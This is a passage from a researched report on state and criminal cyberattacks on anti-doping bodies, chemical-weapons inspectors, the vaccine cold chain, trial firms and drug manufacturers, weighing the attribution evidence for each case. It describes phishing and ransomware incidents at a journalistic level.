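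On 25 August the hackers logged in to the observer's account with the correct password. On 6 September they reset the password of an IOC administrator's account and used it to create new accounts. ADAMS did not require two-step verification. After the August phishing, a WADA employee had suggested making all staff change their passwords, but the agency decided against it because it could "cause issues" for people travelling in Rio. WADA discovered the intrusion on 12 September, when athletes' records appeared online.

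The indictment gives a different explanation of how the hackers got the passwords. Two of the accused officers, Aleksei Morenets and Evgenii Serebriakov, flew to Rio in August to break into Wi-Fi networks that anti-doping officials used. On 19 August an IOC official logged in to ADAMS from Brazil, and the hackers captured the official's username and password. The indictment says that both sets of login details belonged to this official, but the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada says that one account belonged to a WADA employee and the other to an IOC employee.

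The disagreement is hard to resolve. The IOC denied that there was evidence of a break-in to its employee's email, and it never gave WADA its forensic report. A picture on Serebriakov's equipment places him in Rio on 14 August, but it does not prove that he captured a password. In both accounts, the hackers used valid passwords and got in through the IOC's access to ADAMS, part of which was set up for the Games. WADA had let a partner organisation create accounts and could not inspect how that partner protected them.

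WADA said the wider database was not compromised, but the hackers could see information on 11,837 athletes. Canada's anti-doping body, CCES (2016), said the leaked records included exemptions from 2007 and 2008.

### What "Fancy Bears" published

The hackers called themselves the Fancy Bears' Hack Team. In three weeks they published six batches of records on 127 athletes who had competed in Rio. The first batch included the gymnast Simone Biles and the tennis player Venus Williams. The second covered 25 people from eight countries, including Russia, according to *WADA confirms another hacking of its athletes database* (2016).

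Many of the records showed only that an athlete had permission to take a medicine. The group falsely called them "proof of American athletes taking doping", though the records themselves could be genuine. According to Tripwire's *The WADA Hack of Olympic Athletes' Medical Data*, President Vladimir Putin said that he did not approve of the hacking, but that it had helped reveal that apparently healthy athletes had taken banned medicines "giving them an edge in competition".

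In a statement of 5 October 2016, reproduced in Infobae's *Cyber Security Update* (2021), WADA also said that not everything in the group's PDF documents accurately reflected ADAMS. It was still working out how much differed, and asked those affected to report errors. The indictment says that "many" of the WADA documents did not accurately reflect their original form, while one passage of the US Department of Justice's summary says that the hackers modified them "in some instances".

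None of these accounts gives an example. The hackers may have invented a diagnosis or copied real entries into a new layout, and the two would affect the athlete very differently. Athletes could spot a false entry more easily than most victims of an altered leak because they knew their own medical history, but they had to reveal more of that history to refute it. Some publicly explained their conditions to defend their reputations.

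The group sought press coverage by sending Twitter messages to about 116 reporters and exchanging emails with about 70. It asked them to name the group and send it a link to the story. One reporter suggested keywords for searching the stolen files and tried to arrange first refusal on future leaks.

### Bodies that had not yet decided

WADA had already published its findings on Sochi when the hackers struck, so they could discredit the agency but not change the report. Two sports federations still had decisions to make. The indictment alleges that in January 2017 the hackers compromised the computers of at least four officials at the international athletics federation, three weeks before it was due to make a recommendation on readmitting Russia. Around the same time they took more than 100 documents from the head of anti-doping at FIFA, football's governing body. These included evidence behind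 the McLaren investigation, which led FIFA to open its own inquiry into Russian players. Someone who reads such files can learn what evidence the deciding body has and prepare a response.

The hackers got into CCES's network through an official who attended a WADA conference in Lausanne in September 2016. Morenets and Serebriakov allegedly broke into a hotel's Wi-Fi and from there into the official's laptop. The next day the official found a message in the "sent" folder that he or she had not written, with a garbled imitation of a phone's signature line, "Sent from my SamsunCopenhagen". By then the hackers had the official's password, and they stayed in CCES's network in Canada until it went offline on 24 October.

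The attacks continued after the indictment. Microsoft reported another round in 2019, around the time WADA opened a formal procedure against Russia's anti-doping agency. Most of those attempts failed, according to the Sports Integrity Initiative.

### The chemical weapons inspectors

On 4 March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former GRU officer, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. The OPCW, which is based in The Hague and implements the international treaty against chemical weapons, investigated this attack and the use of chemical weapons in Syria.

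Four GRU officers flew to the Netherlands on 10 April 2018 with diplomatic passports, and a Russian embassy official escorted them through customs. They checked into a hotel next to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). On 13 April they parked a rented car with its boot facing the OPCW headquarters. The car contained equipment for intercepting Wi-Fi traffic and collecting passwords, with an antenna hidden under a jacket. Dutch military intelligence stopped the operation and escorted the men out of the country that day, the defence minister told parliament (Dutch Ministry of Defence, *Disruption of a GRU cyber operation in The Hague*, 2018).

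The minister wrote that the men were "making preparations" to hack the OPCW, while the American indictment says they had already switched the equipment on. Neither document alleges that they obtained any data.

The evidence identifying the men caught outside the OPCW is unusually strong. Morenets had a receipt for a taxi from a street behind a GRU headquarters building to a Moscow airport. Data on the abandoned equipment showed that it had connected to the Wi-Fi of the two Lausanne hotels where he and Serebriakov stayed in 2016, which ties the men to the earlier attack on CCES. The equipment had also been used in Malaysia, and the Dutch minister said that one of the officers had taken part in an operation against Malaysia's investigation into the downing of flight MH17.

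The Oman Observer's *Dutch ‘thwart’ Russian cyber attack on OPCW* reports that Dutch officials said it was unclear whether the operation was related to Salisbury. The OPCW had sent out statements about its Salisbury investigation on about 11 and 12 April, so a break-in on the 13th came too late to influence them. The officers may have wanted to find out what else the inspectors knew, or may have been more interested in Syria.

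### The Spiez laboratory

The four men also had train tickets from The Hague to Bern, dated 17 April. The laboratory in nearby Spiez had analysed the Salisbury nerve agent, and Serebriakov had looked it up online the day before he left Moscow. Switzerland's intelligence service said it had helped to prevent "illegal actions against a critical Swiss infrastructure", according to Fox News' *Dutch ousted 2 Russians over alleged Swiss lab hack attempt*. The attack was planned, but no public evidence shows that these officers entered the laboratory's systems.

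In September 2018, journalists first reported that the Netherlands had expelled two men in March. The Dutch and American governments later gave the date as April, and the indictment names four men. The journalists may have confused the operation with the expulsion of two Russian intelligence workers that the Dutch prime minister announced on 26 March, which DW mentions in its report.

Hackers posed as the organisers of the laboratory's September conference on chemical weapons and sent invited experts a Word document that the laboratory had not written, The Local reported. Experts who would ignore a stranger's attachment might well open one that appeared to come from a laboratory they were about to visit. In its *Cyber-Brief Nr. 02/2018* (2018), Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, described malicious documents aimed at an organisation in chemical weapons research. It saw signs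 of Sandworm, a hacking group that Britain identifies as GRU Unit 74455.

The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) accuses Unit 74455 of trying to enter the computer systems of DSTL, Britain's defence laboratory, in April 2018, after the Salisbury poisoning.

### Official accusations and Russia's denials

Most of the accusations came on 4 October 2018. The UK government's *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks* judged the GRU "almost certainly" responsible for the attacks on WADA and the OPCW. It also listed CyberBerkut, which had published the altered version of David Satter's report, as a name associated with the GRU. Global Affairs Canada's *Canada identifies malicious cyber-activity by Russia* (2018) blamed the GRU with "high confidence" for the attacks on WADA, CCES and the OPCW.

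In March 2017, Swiss prosecutors began investigating an attack on WADA's Lausanne office on suspicion of political espionage (The Moscow Times, 2018). The justice department allowed them to prosecute two suspects in October 2018 (The Local, *Swiss launch criminal proceedings against alleged Russian spies*, 2018).

Russia rejected all of this. The Russian embassy in Bern responded before the evidence from The Hague became public. It called the reports about Spiez "simply absurd", according to Swissinfo's *Russian agents ‘tried to spy on Swiss chemicals lab’*, and described the reports about WADA as fairy tales meant to prevent the reinstatement of Russia's anti-doping agency, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss probe Russians over alleged World Anti-Doping Agency hack*. After the evidence came out, Russia's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, dismissed the Dutch allegations as "big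 fantasies", according to DutchNews.nl (2018). That description does not explain why the men had an antenna outside the OPCW.

### How the cases compare with the EMA breach

| | WADA, 2016 | OPCW, 2018 | Spiez laboratory, 2018 | EMA, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was the body judging? | Russian state doping; it had just reported | The Salisbury poisoning and chemical attacks in Syria | The nerve agent used in Salisbury | Whether to recommend COVID-19 vaccines |
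| What did the hackers take? | Athletes' medical and test records, staff emails | Nothing known from the Wi-Fi operation | Nothing known; the officers never arrived | Vaccine documents and internal emails |
| Did they leak or alter it? | Leaked; some data did not match WADA's records | No known leak | No known leak | Leaked; emails genuine but rearranged, with added titles |
| Has a government formally blamed a state? | Yes: Britain, Canada and others blame Russia | Yes: the Netherlands, Britain and others blame Russia | Yes: the US indictment accuses GRU officers of planning an attack | No |

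The WADA case is the closest precedent for the EMA leak. If the indictment is right, a state stole confidential files from a testing body, altered some of them and published them under an invented name. This makes it more plausible that a state was also behind the EMA leak. According to the indictment, officers of Unit 26165 did the hacking, while Unit 74455 ran the website and social media accounts. A similar division of labour could explain why it is hard to connect the EMA's intruders with the leakers.

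But the same motive does not fully apply to the EMA hack. WADA, the OPCW and Spiez were examining alleged Russian wrongdoing, while the EMA was assessing a German and American vaccine.

The similar methods prove little, partly because hackers imitate each other. The UK government says that the GRU disguised itself as North Korean and Chinese hackers when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics, and another service could imitate the GRU. Most of the cases also come from one indictment of one agency's officers, so they cannot show how often other states attack regulators.

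Specific evidence made the earlier accusations convincing. The attacks on WADA and its American counterpart came through about 38 shared internet addresses, and a single pool of bitcoin paid for both a fake WADA domain and the domains used to control malware inside CCES. Nobody has published comparable traces from the EMA's network. Any investigators who have such traces could compare them with the GRU's known infrastructure, which would test Russian involvement far better than the resemblance between the leaks does.

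## Was the phishing of the vaccine cold chain the work of a state?

Nobody has established who sent phishing emails in September 2020 to companies and officials connected with vaccine refrigeration. IBM, which discovered the campaign, suspected a state but never linked the emails to a known group. Criminals were using much the same method at the time. On the public evidence, ordinary crime is at least as likely as espionage.

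### The emails

IBM's security research team, X-Force, published its findings about the phishing on 3 December 2020. The sender posed as an executive of Haier Biomedical, a Chinese company that makes medical refrigerators. The emails looked like requests for quotations, in which a buyer asks a supplier to name its prices.

Melissa Frydrych-Dean, one of the IBM researchers, said in Dark Reading's *Potential Nation-State Actor Targets COVID-19 Vaccine Supply Chain* (2020) that every recipient got the same text. The text said that Haier intended to order from the recipient's company, and it set out conditions, including advance payment for particular refrigeration units and verification by UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency.

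The theft of a password worked as follows:

1. The recipient opened an attached HTML file, the format used for web pages. The browser loaded it from the recipient's own computer, so the attackers did not need a fake login page online, which investigators could have found and taken down.
2. The page showed a blurred document behind a login window.
3. The recipient typed in a password, expecting to see the document.
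4. The page sent the login details to a server that the attackers controlled.

This method does not require malware, and Frydrych-Dean said that IBM had not seen any in the files. *Cyberattacks discovered on vaccine distribution operations* (2020), a New York Times article, reported that a draft contract in the emails contained malware. Frydrych-Dean's account is more reliable because she worked on the investigation.

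### The refrigeration programme

The supposed orders concerned the Cold Chain Equipment Optimisation Platform, a programme run by Gavi, the global vaccine alliance. Gavi's board approved it in 2015 and pledged $250 million over five years to help 55 countries improve their vaccine refrigeration, according to Gavi's internal audit, *Cold Chain Equipment Optimisation Platform (CCEOP)* (2023). UNICEF buys the equipment.

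*Why vaccines need solar power* (Court, 2021) reports that an estimated one billion people rely on health facilities without electricity. Such facilities used to keep vaccines in gas or kerosene refrigerators, which could not reliably hold the right temperature. The programme replaces these with solar models. For places with an unreliable mains supply, it buys ice-lined refrigerators, which stay cold during power cuts.

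The programme's purchases began in 2017, before COVID-19. Its refrigerators were far too warm for long-term storage of the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine. Gavi's *Cold chain equipment technology guide* warns that some older equipment wastes vaccines by letting them freeze. The programme's refrigerators could hold thawed Pfizer doses for a few days, or vaccines that needed only ordinary refrigeration, such as Johnson & Johnson's. An attacker would have learned little from Gavi's programme about how Pfizer shipped its frozen vials.

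IBM thought the attackers had chosen to impersonate Haier because it was reputedly the world's only complete cold chain provider. According to Gavi's audit, Haier had supplied 31% of the programme's units as of 2022, less than the 38% supplied by a competitor, B Medical. A supplier of refrigeration parts would still have had good reason to open an email from Haier.

### Who received the emails, and why they might matter

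By December 2020 IBM had counted at least ten targeted organisations in six countries. Most recipients were executives in sales, procurement, IT and finance, but some emails went to the organisations' help and support pages.

The only target IBM named was the European Commission's Directorate-General for Taxation and Customs Union. It has direct connections to national government networks, so a break-in there might have given the attackers a way into many of the EU's 27 member states. The directorate was also revising the import and export rules for COVID-19 vaccines, according to *COVID-19 vaccine distribution effort targeted by hackers* (Bajak, 2020). Its officials would have known how shipments were supposed to cross borders.

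The solar-panel manufacturers mattered because their products can power refrigerators in places without mains electricity. Petrochemical companies can supply dry ice (frozen carbon dioxide), which Pfizer's shipping boxes needed. Gavi's refrigerators run on mains or solar power instead.

The attackers also wrote to a South Korean software developer and a German website developer. The German company's clients included drug manufacturers, container transport firms and makers of navigation components. An intruder might have found logins for those clients' websites in the company's systems, or used its email accounts to send the clients convincing messages.

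The New York Times article reported no sign that the attackers had targeted Pfizer or Moderna themselves. Bajak reported that Marene Allison, Johnson & Johnson's head of information security, told a conference on the day of IBM's announcement that she trusted the big vaccine developers' defences, but that some third parties might not be as well protected. If the attackers wanted vaccine information, they were looking for it among indirect targets.

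However, some of the targets were only loosely linked to refrigeration. IBM inferred from the products of solar-panel and petrochemical companies that they were likely to be involved in the cold chain, but such companies have many customers outside health care. This weakens the case that a state was responsible, because IBM relied on these links to argue that the attackers had chosen their targets precisely.

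### The 2021 update

Soon after the announcement, IBM found a very similar email sent to a German pharmaceutical company that was involved in vaccine production and appeared to be a client of one of the original targets. IBM then searched further and found 50 more files, connected with emails to 44 companies in 14 countries across Europe, Asia, Africa and the Americas. It published these results on 14 April 2021 in Frydrych-Dean and Zaboeva's *The COVID-19 vaccine's global cold chain continues to be a target*.

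The attackers had sent these emails from 7 to 9 September 2020, almost three months before Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine. The emails mentioned two specific Haier refrigerators, one solar-powered and one ice-lined. The files used some of the same servers as the first set and seemed to show the same blurred document, with the recipient's email address already filled in.

The longer list of targets included at least eight transport organisations, in fields such as aviation and shipping, and six in IT and electronics. Others made medical accessories or pharmaceutical ingredients, or sold COVID-19 tests online. The attackers also wrote to European ministries and departments responsible for transport, public health and trade in special goods.

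The German drug company had a client relationship with an earlier target, which suggests that the attackers were following the supply chain from one company to the next. A spy might do this to map the chain, but criminals also work through lists of business contacts.

### Did the attackers get in?

No public source establishes a successful breach. IBM said in December that it was unclear whether the campaign had worked. The customs directorate confirmed to Raphael Satter (2020), a Reuters reporter, that the hackers had targeted it. The directorate said it had taken steps to "mitigate the attack", but did not say whether anyone had entered a password. IBM did not say whether the emails had been effective when the update appeared, according to Bloomberg's *IBM Uncovers More Attacks Against Covid-19 Vaccine Supply Chain* (2021).

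CBS News' *Hackers are attacking the COVID-19 vaccine supply chain* is less consistent. It cites Nick Rossmann, who led IBM's threat intelligence work, as saying that at least some recipients fell for the scam, but it also says it is unclear whether the hackers breached any systems. Both could be true if two-step verification kept the hackers out. But the article then describes what the hackers were able to do "once inside the network", such as impersonating a company's executives. Neither the article nor IBM's reports name a company where this happened, so the passage probably describes what hackers could do with stolen passwords.

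Rossmann also told CBS News that hackers could spoil vaccine in refrigeration units. That was a warning about a possible later attack, since the files IBM found could only collect login details.

### IBM's case for a state

In its December report, IBM said the campaign had "the potential hallmarks of nation-state tradecraft" but that attribution was "currently unknown". Its case for state involvement rested on the choice of targets, the attackers' knowledge of the products and the lack of an obvious way to make money.

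The attackers' product knowledge is the most persuasive of these. Claire Zaboeva, who helped write both of IBM's reports, told Raphael Satter that the attackers had researched the correct make, model and price of several Haier refrigerators. That is more care than most fraudsters take. Frydrych-Dean and Zaboeva added that the English in the emails suited the education of the employee the attackers impersonated.

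However, since every recipient got the same text, the attackers had to do this research only once. Gavi's guide to the programme is public, and manufacturers advertise their models. The attackers could also have copied a real Haier quotation from a stolen mailbox, which would explain both the correct prices and the suitable English. IBM reported no evidence of this, but copying a quotation would have required much less expertise than IBM supposed.

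The early date is weaker evidence. Frydrych-Dean and Zaboeva thought it meant the attackers were positioning themselves in the vaccine supply network before any COVID-19 vaccine was approved. But large trials were already in the news by September 2020, so criminals could also see that vaccines were coming. A fraudster could also imitate an order under Gavi's programme without waiting for a COVID-19 vaccine, because UNICEF had already been buying refrigerators for three years.

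### Could criminals have made money from it?

IBM argued that criminals were unlikely to put so much effort into a campaign "without a clear path to a cash-out", but other specialists suggested several ways to make money from it. Carl Wearn of the email security company Mimecast told Dark Reading that attackers could use stolen logins for ransomware, which locks a victim's computers until the victim pays. He expected less skilled attackers to look for intellectual property to sell. IBM itself acknowledged that information about vaccine transport might sell for a good price on the black market.

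James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, also suspected a ransomware plan. "There is no intelligence advantage in spying on a refrigerator," he said in the New York Times article. A company that had to keep vaccines cold would have been under great pressure to pay quickly.

The recipients' jobs are also consistent with fraud. Sales, procurement and finance staff deal with prices and payments, so a criminal who can read their email can send a customer a false invoice or change the bank details on a real one. The argument about money is therefore IBM's weakest.

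But Lewis underestimates what a spy could learn from the customs directorate and the transport firms, which knew about more than refrigeration. IBM suspected that the attackers wanted early knowledge of how vaccines would be bought and moved. The EMA's intruders were reportedly looking for similar information. A state could have wanted this information, but that does not prove that a state sent the emails.

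Some outside experts doubted that China was responsible, because Chinese hackers would be unlikely to impersonate an executive of a major Chinese company. The New York Times article concluded that, if they were right, the main suspects would be hackers in Russia and North Korea. The impersonation is poor evidence, since Chinese hackers could have picked a Chinese company to divert suspicion. The list of suspects also leaves out criminals in other countries.

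### Was it part of a larger campaign?

Joe Slowik, a researcher at DomainTools, which investigates internet infrastructure, disputed IBM's view of what the emails were for. He told Raphael Satter that they were "definitely malicious", but that IBM had probably come across "a subset of activity" from a much wider campaign that might not be focused on vaccines.

If Slowik was right, the targeting could have looked precise only because of how IBM searched. Suppose a gang sends 5,000 fake requests for quotations in the names of many companies, and 50 of them use Haier's name and mention vaccine refrigerators. Investigators looking for threats to vaccines would find those 50 and conclude that the whole campaign was aimed at vaccines. IBM had set up its task force to look for threats to the vaccine supply chain, so it could easily have made this mistake.

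The 2021 update does not rule this out. Many of the newly found files had generic names, such as "Draft Contract" and "pdf request for Quotation", whereas the December files had UNICEF and a vaccine project in their names. The emails that IBM described in 2021 mentioned Gavi's programme, but Frydrych-Dean and Zaboeva wrote only about "the available emails" and did not say they had one for every file, so some files may have accompanied emails about something else.

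Slowik gave Reuters no details of the wider campaign, so outsiders can't check his claim either. The day before IBM's announcement, his company, DomainTools, had published *Identifying Network Infrastructure Related to a World Health Organization Spoofing Campaign* (2020), which analyzed a different set of emails. In those emails, attackers imitated the World Health Organization (WHO) and attached a file that opened a genuine WHO report about the pandemic while a hidden program searched the computer for saved passwords.

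DomainTools could not determine who sent the WHO emails. They looked at first like espionage against health organisations, but their malware was of a common type that criminals sell to each other, and more than a dozen similar samples had no obvious connection with the WHO. It considered ordinary criminals, an inexperienced intelligence service using bought tools, and a skilled one disguising itself as a criminal gang. Nothing connects these emails to the ones sent in Haier's name, but they show that a convincing health theme is not enough to attribute an email to an intelligence service.

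### Comparison with ordinary invoice fraud

Criminals used a very similar trick in the same months. Microsoft's *Attackers use Morse code, other encryption methods in evasive phishing campaign* (2021) describes a year-long campaign of emails that imitated routine business transactions.

| | Cold chain emails | Invoice emails |
|---|---|---|
| Known dates | September 2020 | July 2020 to July 2021 |
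| Pretext | Request for quotation, draft contract | Payment receipt, contract, invoice, purchase order |
| Attachment | HTML file | HTML file named to look like a spreadsheet |
| What the recipient saw | Login window in front of a blurred document | Login window in front of a blurred spreadsheet |
| Personal details | Email address already filled in | Email address and sometimes the company's logo |
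| Suspected culprit | Possibly a state (IBM) | Cybercriminals (Microsoft) |

Microsoft took the personal details in the invoice emails as a sign that those attackers had also researched their targets. The attackers changed how they hid their code every 37 days on average, and at one point converted part of it into Morse code. Research and persistence are therefore not reliable signs of a state attacker.

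The pandemic theme does not prove that a state was behind the phishing. Palo Alto Networks' *Fake Websites Used in COVID-19 Themed Phishing Attacks* tracked pandemic-themed phishing from January 2020 to February 2021 and found pages that imitated Pfizer and BioNTech. Bob Rudis of the security company Rapid7 told Dark Reading that people had recently been registering more domains with vaccine-related names, and he expected fraudsters to use them to sell fake vaccines.

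The cold chain emails were still more detailed than the lures Microsoft lists, which are generic and do not involve a United Nations purchasing programme or particular refrigerators. Nothing shows that the same people ran both campaigns. The invoice attackers collected many of their passwords through pages on what appear to be other organisations' websites, whereas the cold chain attackers mostly used a group of similarly named domains. The similarity between the campaigns establishes only that criminals knew the method and found it worth using for a year.

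### What the domain names reveal

The cold chain campaign's domains had technical-sounding names such as "routermanager", "serverrouter" and "mailerdeamon". The sender's email address used Haier Biomedical's name, but none of the other domains IBM published refers to Haier, Gavi or vaccines. The attackers could have used the same servers to collect passwords with quite different emails, which fits Slowik's theory. But a spy might also choose a dull name to avoid attention, and recipients had little reason to notice the domain because the login page opened from their own computers.

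Many of the domains differed only in their endings: .cf, .ga, .gq, .ml and .tk. These endings belong to the Central African Republic, Gabon, Equatorial Guinea, Mali and Tokelau, a Pacific territory of New Zealand. They are not evidence of the attackers' nationality, because people in other countries could register such domains. Microsoft's *Widespread credential phishing campaign* (2021) describes another operation that used a wide variety of domains, including free ones under country-code endings. Cheap, disposable domains suit both criminals and spies who expect to lose them.

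### What CISA said, and how others retold it

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, circulated IBM's findings the same day. In a short notice, *IBM Releases Report on Cyber Actors Targeting the COVID-19 Vaccine Supply Chain* (2020), it summarised the emails and encouraged companies in Operation Warp Speed, the US government's vaccine programme, and those involved in vaccine storage and transport to read IBM's report. CISA called the attackers "cyber actors" and did not accuse a state or publish a separate attribution.

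Some news coverage stated the accusation more firmly than its sources did. Security Affairs' *Hackers are targeting COVID-19 vaccine cold chain* said that CISA had warned of attacks by "nation-state actors", but CISA's notice does not use that phrase. In April 2021 Bloomberg wrote that IBM had said it believed a nation-state was responsible, but IBM's December report had only called this a possibility.

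IBM added to the confusion by issuing a press notice on the day of the report that dropped the word "potential" and said the campaign "has the hallmarks of a state-sponsored attack". Readers could reasonably have thought that IBM was more certain than its researchers were. Those who then saw CISA pass on the findings might also have assumed that the US government had independently confirmed them.

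### Later findings

In the 2021 update, Frydrych-Dean and Zaboeva wrote that they still could not clearly attribute the phishing. They considered a state the more likely culprit because countries were competing for vaccines. This is an argument about motive, and nothing in the additional files identified the attackers. No government or security company appears to have publicly named a culprit since then.

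Lewis had predicted that the purpose would become clear only once vaccine distribution began and somebody used the stolen passwords. But no public report appears to connect these emails with a later ransomware attack, theft of information or disruption of deliveries. The attackers may have obtained few useful passwords, or a spy may have used the passwords without being noticed. Companies that were broken into may also have kept it to themselves.

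## Which manufacturers, trial firms and university laboratories were attacked?

Between March 2020 and May 2021, hackers attacked a trial clinic in London, a trial-software company in Philadelphia, several drug manufacturers, a cold-storage company and a laboratory at the University of Oxford. The clearest cases involved ransomware. Journalists and a security company also accused Chinese hackers of spying on laboratories in Spain and vaccine manufacturers in India, but nobody reported that the alleged spying had stopped any vaccine work.

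| Target | Role | Date | Reported effect | Suspected culprit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammersmith Medicines Research | Early clinical trials | March 2020 | Volunteers' records published | Criminals (the Maze group) |
| Spanish laboratories | Vaccine research | Reported September 2020 | Unspecified data stolen | China, according to unnamed sources |
| eResearchTechnology | Trial software | September 2020 | Systems offline for about two weeks | Criminals, unnamed |
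| Dr. Reddy's | Indian partner for Russia's Sputnik V vaccine | October 2020 | Plants closed worldwide | Criminals, unnamed |
| Americold | Cold storage | November 2020 | Phones, email, stock and order systems disrupted | Unknown |
| Fareva | Filling vials for CureVac | December 2020 | Production nearly halted | Unknown |
| Oxford's Division of Structural Biology | COVID-19 research | February 2021 | Access to laboratory systems exposed | Unknown |
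| Serum Institute and Bharat Biotech | Vaccine manufacture | Reported March 2021 | Weak servers found; no theft reported | China, according to the security company Cyfirma |
| Siegfried | Filling vials for Pfizer–BioNTech | May 2021 | Several sites stopped | Unknown |

### A London trial clinic

Hammersmith Medicines Research runs early trials of new medicines on volunteers and had helped to test an Ebola vaccine. When hackers attacked it, the company was in talks with other firms about possibly testing a coronavirus vaccine, according to *Hackers ‘without conscience’ demand ransom from dozens of hospitals and labs* (Gallagher, 2020).

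IT staff at Hammersmith Medicines Research discovered an attack on Saturday 14 March 2020. Malcolm Boyce, the managing director, said that they repelled it and restored the computer systems the same day, CIO Dive reported. The company refused to pay a ransom. But the attackers, a criminal group called Maze, had copied files, and by 21 March they had published some of them. Good backups can let a company restore locked computers without paying, but they don't stop attackers from publishing stolen files.

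The files were eight to 20 years old and included volunteers' proof of identity, their medical backgrounds and the vaccine studies they had joined. Computer Weekly's *Cyber gangsters hit UK medical research lorganisation poised for work on Coronavirus* reported that thousands of people were affected, and that Maze had publicly promised not to attack medical research organisations during the pandemic just days before it published the files.

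The clinic then had to warn the people whose records Maze had taken, and *Update to Maze's ransomware attack on Hammersmith Medicines Research* (Dissent, 2020) reports that this was difficult. No source reports that the attack delayed a vaccine trial. It could still have made recruitment harder, because trial clinics depend on volunteers who trust them with their medical histories.

### The trial-software company

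The attack on eResearchTechnology (ERT) affected more organisations. Researchers used the Philadelphia company's software to collect data in hundreds of clinical trials, some of them for COVID-19 vaccines. ERT claimed on its website that about 75% of the trials behind the previous year's American drug approvals had used its software, according to BioSpace's *Clinical Trial Software Company Hit by Massive Ransomware Attack*.

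Ransomware hit ERT on 20 September 2020. The company took its systems offline that day, called in the FBI and outside specialists, and began to restore service on 2 October. In the meantime, some researchers had to track their patients with pen and paper. ERT did not say how many trials the attack affected or whether it had paid the attackers, and nobody publicly identified them.

Two ERT customers, the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb and the trial contractor IQVIA, said they had few problems because they had backed up their data. IQVIA was helping to run AstraZeneca's vaccine trial, but BioSpace does not establish whether that trial used ERT's software. Pfizer's and Johnson & Johnson's trials were unaffected, according to CPO Magazine's *Ransomware Attack on a Major Health Tech Firm*.

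Just after the attack, IQVIA told reporters that there had been "limited impact on our clinical trials operations" and that it knew of no stolen data. In November, however, IQVIA's *Defending Data Security in the Time of COVID* (2020) stated that the attack had affected data collection and "potentially delayed progress on vital research". The statements are compatible, because the first was about IQVIA's own trials and the second about ERT's customers in general. But the second came from an advertisement for a rival product, so IQVIA had a reason to emphasise the harm. No published figure shows how much time any vaccine trial lost.

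### Manufacturers and a cold-storage company

Dr. Reddy's, a drug company based in Hyderabad, told the Indian stock exchange on 22 October 2020 that it had detected a cyberattack. ThePrint's *Dr Reddy’s hit by cyberattack days after India approves trial* reported that the company had isolated its data centres and closed all its plants around the world. The company expected all services to be back within 24 hours. Six days later it confirmed that the attackers had used ransomware, and said it had not yet established whether personal data had been breached, according to The Hindu.

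The timing of the attack looked suspicious because India had approved Dr. Reddy's trial of the Russian vaccine Sputnik V only days earlier. However, the company made many other medicines, so a criminal would have had reason to attack it even without the vaccine. Dr. Reddy's (2020) announced that the trial had begun by 1 December, after a government laboratory gave the necessary clearance. Another firm, JSS Medical Research, ran the trial on the company's behalf. There is no public evidence that the attack delayed it.

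Fareva, a French contract manufacturer, was preparing to fill vials with CureVac's mRNA vaccine at two sites in France, according to CHEManager's *Fareva in Fill & Finish Deal for CureVac Vaccine* (2020). In December 2020, soon after the EMA disclosed its breach, Fareva announced that it had also suffered a cyberattack. Production almost stopped, and the company sent employees home indefinitely. Managers would neither confirm nor deny that ransomware was responsible. These details come from a French local newspaper through a poorly translated summary on HackNotice, a breach-alert service, so they are less certain than those about Dr. Reddy's. CureVac's vaccine had not been approved, so the slowdown did not interrupt deliveries of it to the public.

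The Swiss company Siegfried filled vials with the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine, which was already in use, at its plant in Hameln, Germany. It detected malware on 21 May 2021 and stopped work at multiple sites. The Hameln plant restarted during the week of 31 May, according to a news item quoted by the chemistry blogger Chemjobber (2021). If the plant stopped on the day of the discovery, it was idle for at least ten days. The item does not give the number of vaccine doses delayed. Siegfried expected a revenue shortfall in the first half of the year and a recovery by the end of the year. Chemjobber treated the attack as ransomware, although the company had mentioned only malware.

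A cyberattack in November 2020 disrupted phones, email, inventory management and order fulfilment at Americold, which ran 183 refrigerated warehouses and employed about 13,000 people (Dissent, 2020, *Cold storage giant Americold hit by cyberattack, services impacted*, citing BleepingComputer). Americold's customers were mainly food producers, retailers and caterers, and the report does not mention vaccines in its warehouses. The case shows that attackers could disrupt a large cold-storage operator, but it is not evidence of harm to vaccine supplies.

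### Why an outage can hurt a developer without any theft

A vaccine has to go through every stage of production, so a stoppage at one supplier can delay the whole supply. If a plant that fills one million doses a week closes for two weeks, the developer falls two million doses behind schedule, even if it has plenty of finished mRNA in its freezers. It can catch up only if that plant or another has spare capacity.

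Switching to another plant is slow because the new manufacturer must learn the process and give regulators evidence that the process works there. The EMA had raised major objections to the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine partly because manufacturing certificates were missing. A developer with only one approved filling plant therefore has few options during an outage, while one with several can move some of the work.

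Losing access to records can also stop work. Warehouse staff may be unable to ship properly chilled vaccine because they cannot tell which batch is on which shelf, and a manufacturer may be unable to release sound vials without the results of its quality checks.

Delays in a trial can affect the evidence. The main result of the Pfizer–BioNTech trial depended on 170 cases of illness. If a software failure had kept researchers from confirming cases, they would have had to wait longer for that result. Researchers can continue a trial on paper, but someone later has to copy the records into the database and check for errors. Participants may also forget symptoms they didn't write down at the time.

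Some of the disruption comes from victims' own precautions, as when ERT and Dr. Reddy's disconnected their systems. This is often sensible, because a company that has just found an intruder does not know which systems the intruder has reached. But a fairly small infection can then cause a large outage, and customers may stay disconnected from a supplier until they are confident it is safe.

### How NotPetya stopped vaccine production at Merck

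None of the companies attacked during the pandemic published the number of doses it lost. The best measured example is from 27 June 2017, when malware called NotPetya disrupted manufacturing, research and sales at Merck, an American drug company that makes several vaccines.

It came through a supplier, though one with no connection to medicine. Companies in Ukraine used an accounting program called M.E.Doc to send tax and invoice data to the government. The Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), quoted Merck's internal investigation, which gives this sequence:

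1. Before 14 April 2017, hackers broke into the company that supplied M.E.Doc and gained access to the program's source code and its system for distributing updates.
2. They added backdoors, or hidden ways in, to the updates.
3. Merck's server in Ukraine regularly checked for new versions and automatically received the altered ones.
4. The hackers could then send commands to the infected systems and collect information from them. They disguised this traffic as routine update checks.

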